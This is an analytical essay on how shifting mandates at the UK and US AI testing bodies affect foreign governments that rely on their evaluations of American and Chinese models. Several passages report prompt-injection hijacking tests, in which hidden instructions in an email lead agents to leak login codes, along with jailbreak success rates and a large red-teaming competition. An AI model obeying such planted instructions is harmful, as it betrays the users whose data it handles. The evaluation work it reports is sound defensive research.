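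Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The fear is reasonable, because the administration wants American AI to dominate world markets and the centre has orders to help. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan experts who would serve the public.

None of these accounts gives an example of anyone changing a result, so the claim that the White House might alter findings remains a worry about the future. The concern that the centre is being kept quiet has a much firmer basis. The centre reportedly had instructions to stop publishing, it has published little since June, and senators and congressmen from both parties have complained.

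The optimists and the critics could both be right, since the centre might gain influence and money while its results stay inside the government. That could be worthwhile for the US if it led to better decisions about dangerous models. Other countries would gain less, because those decisions affect them too but they would not see the evidence.

In their safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found and none from the US centre, as Transformer pointed out. The US centre may well have found some too and reported them privately, but a foreign ministry reading the reports has no way to know whether it did.

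## Can another state still use the test results?

Another state can still use many of the results that the US centre has published. A new mandate changes the decisions around a measurement more easily than the measurement itself, and it can affect the evidence in five ways:

- which risks the testers look for
- which models they test, and which they pick for comparison
- how the government presents the results
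- how much of the method and data it discloses
- whether the testing continues, so that readers can compare new results with old ones

Suppose testers send an AI assistant 100 emails containing hidden malicious instructions, and it obeys 37 of them. That result holds even if their minister calls the assistant a threat to the nation, their orders limit them to studying hacking, they never try the emails on a domestic product, they keep the wording secret, and they lose their funding a month later. A competent laboratory that repeated the test would get a similar number. But a foreign reader couldn't tell whether the domestic product is any better, or whether next year's version of the assistant will be.

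The US centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is an example. It was published in September 2025, almost four months after Lutnick rewrote the centre's instructions.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The main findings were:

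- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.
- Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions if they ran on DeepSeek's most secure model than if they ran on American frontier models.
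- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". For states such as Kenya and Indonesia, American AI is also foreign. Congressman Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

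The centre was more careful in its own text. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its disclaimers that including a model did not imply "recommendation or endorsement", or superiority over any other model, and that the measurements had known "methodological limitations".

The detailed scores fit the disclaimers better than they fit Lutnick's summary. In December CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for all of the same models except GPT-5-mini. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored only 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%. NIST's findings were accurate, but they were about the best American model. The only American model in the comparison that anyone can download was gpt-oss, and V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks. A government that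 wanted to run a model on its own computers could therefore have read the same data as favouring DeepSeek, at least on ability.

### Hijacking rates are the easiest to reuse

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how such tests work. The centre used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job. An attacker has hidden another instruction in material the agent has to read, such as an email telling it to send a login code to a stranger. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, and the success rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

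Another state can reuse such a result because nobody wants an assistant that gives away login codes and defining success requires no political judgement. The state can also check the work because the centre published its additions to the software.

The centre first described this work in January 2025, under its old name and mandate, when it attacked an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harms that NIST later listed for DeepSeek (phishing emails, malware and stolen login credentials) closely resemble the tasks in the January tests. The centre kept this type of measurement after its mandate changed, but the main subject changed from an American model to Chinese ones.

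The exact rates are less dependable, because they vary with the attacker's effort. The strongest existing attack against Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, but the best attack that testers from the US centre and the UK institute designed for that model worked 81% of the time. On another set of five tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The "12 times more likely" figure therefore describes particular attacks against particular models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports a separate result for DeepSeek R1, which is less secure than the model behind that ratio. R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, and a determined attacker could probably raise both rates.

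A later competition supports this caution. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, but some models were much more vulnerable than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A ranking of models is therefore likely to be more reliable than the ratio between two scores.

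The ranking also has to compare individual models, not countries. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. When the centre used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A procurement office that had concluded from the DeepSeek report that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

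Another state can also reuse jailbreak rates if it knows what the testers compared. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, they tested American models with the filters used in their public versions. They tested Chinese models without added filters, because someone who hosts an open-weight model doesn't get any. This comparison is sensible for a ministry choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but less so if a contractor would add filters to the Chinese model. An open-weight model's resistance to jailbreaks also does little to stop a capable criminal, who can download the model and remove its refusals.

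### Findings that depend on American priorities

The test for Chinese government narratives most clearly follows American priorities. The centre asks a model politically sensitive questions and calculates the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The "four times as many" figure therefore compares fairly small percentages.

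Test results depend heavily on the language used. CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic.

Independent tests suggest that the centre measured a real effect. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless topics but only 18% of those about the claims. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

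The behaviour may depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and found that DeepSeek R1's answers differed markedly from those of other models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The US centre had run DeepSeek's downloadable models itself and still found the narratives, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website cannot explain them all. It is unclear why Amazon's version behaved differently. Most of the comparison models were Western, and a different set might have given another result.

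The evaluation was political in its choice of question. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complained that the centre had not tested American models for American bias. Hartford makes uncensored AI models and called the evaluation a "hit piece", so he is not a neutral critic, but the complaint is fair. Chinese developers work under censorship laws, which is a good reason to test their models first, but not a reason to leave out every other government. A foreign ministry could use the results to keep a model away from questions about Taiwan, but not to decide which model is politically neutral.

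Hartford also stressed that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. This is a useful correction, since Lutnick's word "dangerous" might suggest otherwise, but it doesn't prove that there are no backdoors. Hartford also accused the centre of blurring the difference in risk between using DeepSeek's own service, which exposes data to servers in China, and running the model locally, which does not. A buyer should consider the two separately, though the hijacking problem applies to both.

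Some of Hartford's other objections are weaker. The centre did include an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, although it left out Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral. Hartford attributed the poor jailbreak results to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training. That may well be the cause, but a buyer would still get a model with that weakness.

### How far behind is China?

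American officials also want to know how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures.

The centre bases its estimate on item response theory, a method from psychology, and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre fits these values to all the results at once, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

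DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The centre expresses the lag in months by finding when the leading American models had V4 Pro's ability.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks account for most of the gap. The centre had run V4 Pro on only part of one and estimated the rest, had kept another private, and had scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. They cited an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar method on other benchmarks and puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. They also thought the centre's simple test software understates what models can do with the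 coding tools their developers train them to use. Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

The centre had addressed part of this by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. It had also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make deliberate bias unlikely, but they don't show that the nine benchmarks are the right ones. A foreign reader can safely conclude that V4 Pro was some months behind. For a buyer, whether the gap was five months or eight matters less than whether the model can do the job.

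In its evaluation of V4 Pro, the centre also found that DeepSeek was now cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This reversed a 2025 finding, less than eight months old, that an American model was cheaper. Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted this result, so the centre's decision to publish it is some evidence that its mandate had not biased its measurements.

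### Gaps in the series

A state that wanted to follow Chinese models over time would have had trouble, because the centre kept changing what it reported.

| Model and date | Capabilities | Hijacking | Government narratives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, with new questions | No |
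| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the UK institute | Hacking only | No | No | No |

As CAISI warned, the two sets of narrative scores are not comparable either, because it had expanded the set of questions in between. The narrative results were already missing in May 2026, a month before the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews, so that instruction can't fully explain the omission Khanna complained about.

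All five evaluations are about Chinese models, but they include useful figures on American ones, which CAISI tested for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5 on a test of writing attack software. All three did much better than GLM-5.2, which matters to anybody worried about hacking. But CAISI publishes these figures only when a Chinese release prompts a report, and only for the American models it picks.

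### Why a summary without methods cannot be checked

A reader who learns only that one model is "12 times more likely" to obey an attacker doesn't know whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%. Even 8% may still be too high for a bank. The reader also doesn't know how many scenarios the testers ran, whether they designed attacks for each model, or how many attempts they allowed. Without the method, the reader can't check the claim by repeating the test or looking for flaws in it, and can only decide whether to trust the summary.

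The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) sets out what evaluators should disclose at a minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to inform
- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The institute illustrates uncertainty with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If testers repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. The same kind of calculation gives a range of about 79% to 92% for a second model that answers 87 correctly. These ranges overlap so much that the second model may not be better, and readers would miss this in a summary that only named the "winner".

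Test settings also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that the model's developer recommends. For writing attack software, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI released six days later. Neither document explains the difference, which is too small to change anyone's policy.

The GLM-5.2 assessment meets most of the Canadian standard. The centre listed the computers and settings it used, stated which safeguards were on, and warned that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results. But it did not state its own interests, although it has orders to protect American technology from foreign regulation. NIST at least wrote in the DeepSeek release that the centre's role was to help advance American leadership in AI.

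Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some things secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would withhold test questions containing dangerous knowledge, and details that would help people break a model's safeguards. It would also withhold many of the questions in any test that developers could otherwise use to train their models. These reasons answer part of Hartford's complaint about "secret benchmarks". The institute recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with invented examples, so that outsiders can still judge the test.

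None of these reasons justifies withholding a result just because it would embarrass a company or a government. They justify the halt in US publication only for details that would help attackers or spoil a test.

The Canadian institute would share more information with "trusted actors", such as governments and members of the Network, than with the public. Most states are not members, so they would need a separate arrangement to see more than the public version. The institute's advice is not binding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance document that the Network completed that year to make evaluations more comparable, but that document is not binding either. Shortly before the UK renamed its institute, Thurnherr warned in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) that the factors behind decisions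 to share information fluctuate and need continuous monitoring.

### An invented purchase

A hypothetical country of four million people has its own language and no AI testers. Its government wants a three-year contract for an assistant that answers questions about benefits, permits and school places, and reads the letters and forms that people upload. One bidder offers a closed American model as an online service. Another would run GLM-5.2 on the government's own servers.

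The table rates how fully the government could have answered its questions from published British and American test results in 2024, and how fully it can in late 2026. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Question | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse: could somebody use the model to hack? | Partly, from joint tests of two American models | Yes, for several American and Chinese models |
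| Cyber misuse: could a letter with hidden instructions hijack the assistant? | Hardly; the US centre's detailed results came in January 2025 | Partly, from simulated office tasks |
| Biological misuse: would it help somebody make a weapon? | Partly, from the same joint tests | Partly, from tests of what models know and refuse |
| Bias: does it treat some citizens worse than others? | Hardly; two small British studies | No |
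| Local-language safety: do its safeguards work in our language? | Hardly; one joint exercise covered several languages | No |
| Reliability: does it give correct answers about our services? | No, only general tests of knowledge | No, only general tests of knowledge |

The test results on hacking have improved despite both changes of mandate, and they are detailed enough to be useful. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to develop attack software when the testers left out the malicious framing. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

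Unfortunately, this is the evidence that the government needs least. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack is unlikely to ask the benefits assistant, and can download GLM-5.2 anyway. The hijacking results are more relevant, because strangers will upload documents. Those results somewhat favour the closed American models, but they don't show whether an attack written in the local language would work better.

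The questions about bias, language and local services matter most to the people who will use the assistant. The UK has since excluded bias from its institute's work, and the US centre is concerned only with foreign political bias. Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with party talking points varied widely between languages. Other model behaviour may vary as much, so the government can't assume that safeguards tested in English will work in its own language.

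The last question has little to do with any change of mandate. A foreign institute was never likely to test whether a model knows this country's rules on housing benefit, so the government would have had to check that itself in 2024 too.

The government also needs evidence that doesn't exist yet, because the supplier will probably replace the model during the three-year contract. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that a foreign institute stops, narrows or withholds a test the government relies on. The chance of no disruption over three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of at least one is 0.488, or about 49%.

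This calculation treats the years as independent, which they probably aren't. A government that halts publication one year is more likely than usual to keep it halted the next. If disruptions cluster, the chance of at least one during the contract is lower than 49%, but a disruption that does occur is more likely to last until the contract ends.

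## What have relying states lost, and how have they responded?

The country in the last example is hypothetical, and real governments seem to have relied less on foreign test results than the worry about them implies. No government is known to have written a finding by the UK institute or the US centre into its laws or software purchasing rules. So when the two mandates changed in 2025, no foreign certificate lapsed and no regulator abroad lost the legal basis for a decision.

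Other governments lost information, most obviously when the US centre largely stopped publishing in June 2026. Events that year also showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users and Britain's testers from the models.

### What each state takes from the two bodies

The best evidence that other countries depend on the UK institute comes from April 2026. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and the UK institute was the only government body outside the US allowed to test it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

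Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Nobody has shown that the ministers and central bankers based any decision at those meetings on the British results. But an official in Ottawa or Canberra who wanted an independent view of the model had few other sources.

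The table gives a rough placing of six governments among the four forms of reliance.

| Government | What it takes from British or American work | Form of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Published results and shared methods | Information and methods, perhaps confidential sharing |
| Australia | Published results and shared methods | Information and methods, perhaps confidential sharing |
| Singapore | Joint tests with both bodies, and shared methods | Methods |
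| Kenya | Joint tests and shared methods, through the Network | Information and methods |
| European Union | Shared methods, through the Network | Methods, alongside its own legal powers |
| New Zealand | Published reports | Information, perhaps confidential sharing |

Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the UK and the US. So if Peter Kyle kept his promise to share results privately with allies, these three probably benefited, though outsiders can't check whether they did.

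Testing methods have spread more widely than test results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that the UK often helped to set them up. Some of those bodies now produce guidance that the British use. Singapore's institute is closer to a partner than a dependant, since it tested a model jointly with the UK and US as early as 2024.

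Kenya's position is weaker. It belongs to the Network and took part in a joint exercise in 2025 that tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The exercise gave Kenya evidence about how the models perform in Kiswahili, on which British and American tests provide little evidence. But Kenya depended on other members being willing to run it.

New Zealand is outside the Network. It nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the UK institute housed. New Zealand has therefore had some say in how others summarise the evidence, but it has no comparable say in what the UK and US bodies test.

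None of this amounts to recognition. The closest legal provision is a clause in the EU's AI Act that lets assessment bodies from other countries check certain high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. It does not cover the UK institute's or the US centre's tests of general-purpose models.

States have therefore only partly built their assurance on the UK and US institutes. Governments have used British and American work to understand the risks and learn how to test, but they still make their own decisions. A government that only reads reports can switch to another tester's, if that tester has access to the model.

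### The Network drops "safety" from its name

The Network's ten members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" and "institutes" from the name. The UK became its coordinator. The US, the Network's first chair, stayed a member.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That may be true, but the old name had also become awkward. The group's two best-known members had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year, and a title about measurement was probably more acceptable to the Trump administration, though no member has confirmed that this was a reason for the change.

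If members gave up the Network's old name to keep the US in, they lost little. The American centre has expertise that the other members want, and the Network's work had always been mostly about methods. Members also kept the principle that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, which matters a great deal to Kenya and much less to the US Department of Commerce.

The San Diego meeting produced a list of points on which members agreed. Besides the principles on transparency and uncertainty, they wanted evaluators to build in quality checks, such as reading through what the model actually did, even when money is short. Evaluators should also describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists. (The health ministry that has to choose between two models would be grateful for that last one.)

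According to the AI Security Institute, members did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, or whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how what the test measures could lead to real-world harm. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but not on how to do it.

They met again in Seoul in July 2026, around another research conference, and completed their first guidance document at about the same time. It is written for third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, and covers four things:

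- how to define the purpose of a test and choose benchmarks that fit it
- how to keep tests comparable, both in the settings used to run the model and in the scoring of its answers
- how to get a model to perform at the level relevant to the test
- how to run the test, keep logs and find errors

The document builds on NIST's AI 800-2 guide, so American methods were still reaching other countries a month after the White House reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its model reviews. States that rely on these methods lost much less in 2026 than states that rely on test results.

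Three members also published answers to questions left over from San Diego. Canada's was the advice on what evaluators should disclose. Singapore's institute published a guide to testing a complete system, such as a chatbot with its filters, instructions and databases, instead of the model alone. The guide recommended realistic test environments, representative data, and a combination of fixed rules, AI graders and human judges. The hypothetical government with the benefits assistant could use it to investigate questions that the published results didn't answer.

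The French institute, INESIA, gave advice for evaluators who have too little time, computing power, access or expertise, as most countries do. It advised them to establish first which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It then recommended running a light test to look for signs of a problem before starting a thorough one.

The members align their methods but do not recognise one another's results. UK AISI expects the shared guidance to "enhance comparability between evaluations". If Canada and Japan test the same model in comparable ways, each can make better use of the other's report, though neither has to accept it. Mutual recognition would require comparable tests, so the guidance is a necessary step towards it, but the members have announced no plan to adopt it. They intend to write further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

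### What the June export ban did

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It had given Mythos 5, a more powerful version, only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

The order applied to foreigners inside the US as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

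Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak finding a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own. Foreign governments could not judge who was right, though the decision also affected their banks, hospitals and security teams.

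The ban also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries who were using the models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the US government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

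Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing ten days before the export ban, which was compulsory and issued under different powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the ban as a reminder that the government can require what a company had been offering voluntarily.

Foreign institutes probably lost their access, though nobody has confirmed it. The ban covered any foreign national, with no publicly known exception for government testers, and Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the US. She stressed that the UK institute had tested both before their release, but did not say whether it could still use them.

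In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had brought in the UK institute, the US government and several private groups to attack its safeguards. The institute's findings, and the advice on cyber defence that it and the NCSC had given to companies, were as useful on 13 June as they had been on 11 June. Testing before release therefore protected the UK against part of the loss, whereas a foreign body that had planned to start testing after the release had no findings.

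The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again to a restricted group. On 30 June, after a review by the department, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter to the company, as Miller (2026) reported that day in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users in allied countries got access back on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. The episode had lasted less than three weeks.

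Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to the Ukrainian report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on the technology site TechCrunch. The US centre was not central to the dispute. It was also not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are handled. A foreign government that wants early warning of a dangerous flaw may therefore need contacts elsewhere in Washington, even if it has good relations with the centre.

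Lifting the ban also did not give anyone a right to test the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access.

### Britain loses its early look

The UK institute could not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic released the model in early September to a set of American organisations. This was the first time it had bypassed the British testers before a release. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

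The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked that US agencies test new models before the UK institute did. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, is one of the officials who reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing.

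An unnamed American official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason is fair. If a new model can find security holes in American networks, the government will want to close them before more people have the model. But that would justify a short delay, and the British testers were unlikely to attack those networks. The claim about existing policy is harder to assess. The UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Both facts could fit the policy if US agencies had already finished with those models, but the policy could also have been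 newer than the official suggested.

The request may have affected several products. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It is unclear which of these models the UK institute had been able to test.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was more than five weeks, because Anthropic had been holding that model back since the start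 of September.

Such a gap is an inconvenience for a state that only reads British reports, because a result is still useful if it arrives in October instead of September. It is worse for an ally that hopes for a private warning before release, because a late warning loses almost all its value.

The episode also showed that states relying on British tests still depend indirectly on Washington, which many governments may not have realised. A ministry in Nairobi or Wellington might turn to British results because it distrusts American ones. It has reason to trust the UK institute's judgement, since the institute has been willing to criticise American models. But the institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, and a developer is unlikely to agree if the White House objects.

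Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy group, called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thought any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". His view looks too gloomy on present evidence, because access returned within weeks and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. It can also test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. But the two years are not over, and nothing in the October reversal prevents another request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who view the institute much more favourably, also concluded that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

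### How governments responded

Few of the measures that look like responses to the British and American changes began that way.

| Measure | Date | Resources or powers | Connection with the UK and US changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute | Launched November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Older than both changes of mandate |
| Australia's institute | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Followed them, but fulfilled an earlier aim |
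| EU power to evaluate models | In force since 2 August 2026 | Compulsory access, backed by fines | In a law passed in 2024 |
| ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 | September 2026 | Access granted by Anthropic | Followed months of talks |
| British spending on AI capacity | Described to Parliament in June 2026 | £1.6 billion | Defended after the export ban, but not created by it |
| British lobbying over access | September to October 2026 | Restored the institute's early access | A direct response |

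Australia was a founding member of the Network and signed the Seoul statement on cooperation in 2024, but it had no institute of its own until it created the new one. The government presented the institute as a way to monitor and test AI for Australians, and did not blame the UK or the US. Its funding is about a quarter of what the UK institute spends in a year, so it will probably have to keep borrowing British methods. It could still test what Australia cares about and others neglect.

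The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI's analysis contrasts the EU's published legal basis with the secret threshold in the American order.

However, a legal power does not make testing easy. RUSI points out that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and revealing a weakness to it could cost them money. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term.

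The AI Act's reach is also limited, because it covers only models that companies offer in the EU. It would not obviously have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, and a company facing an American export ban would have had to choose which government to disobey. The Act is most useful for models already on sale in Europe, whereas the UK's voluntary arrangement, when it works, gives earlier access.

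British ministers have not tried to copy the EU. In the Lords debate in June, one peer asked for the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model in the UK. The minister answered that the government preferred to support sector regulators. Even a new British law could not have forced Anthropic to share what the US government had told it to withhold.

The UK relied on diplomacy. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes to restore access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also promised to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. That will be difficult while Trump argues that American developers should largely police themselves.

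The UK's lobbying worked, and it is the clearest case of a government responding to a specific loss. The UK had a close alliance with the US, a minister with time to pursue the matter, and an institute whose findings the companies valued. Most relying states could not repeat this. Kenya, for example, has less to offer in exchange.

Some politicians and researchers concluded more broadly that countries need their own AI models. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, warned in the same debate that access to American models might be restricted again. He argued that the UK could train its own for "millions of pounds, not billions". The minister preferred to spend on parts of the industry where Britain is strong, such as new kinds of chips. The £1.6 billion she cited consists of £500 million for investment in AI companies and £1.1 billion for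 hardware, with nothing for testing.

The American export ban strengthened the case for sovereign AI projects but was not the reason for them. At about the time of the ban, British defence and technology firms, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, announced that they would help design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had just published a package of measures on technological independence. RUSI's analysis links both to the pressure for sovereignty that the American restrictions increased, but plans of this size take longer than a few days to prepare. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, dates from February 2026, four months before the ban.

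Other countries may respond by using more open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A state that adopts one of these Chinese models still needs testers, and it can't be sure that the company will release the weights of the next version.

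## What can protect a relying state when a foreign institute changes course?

The US government cannot switch off an open-weight model that another state runs itself, but that state may still depend on foreign testers. No statute fixes the mandate of the UK institute or the US centre, and no known agreement requires either government to warn states that use the test results before it changes the mandate again. A relying state therefore has to protect itself mainly through its own decisions.

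### The missing statutes

The UK government promised legislation for its institute but did not deliver it. In a statement to UK Parliament after the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers said legislation would place the institute "on a statutory footing", with "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI". That November, Peter Kyle told a conference that the bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body, independent of his department, Tech Monitor reported. The same month, a minister in the House of Lords repeated the promise of a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

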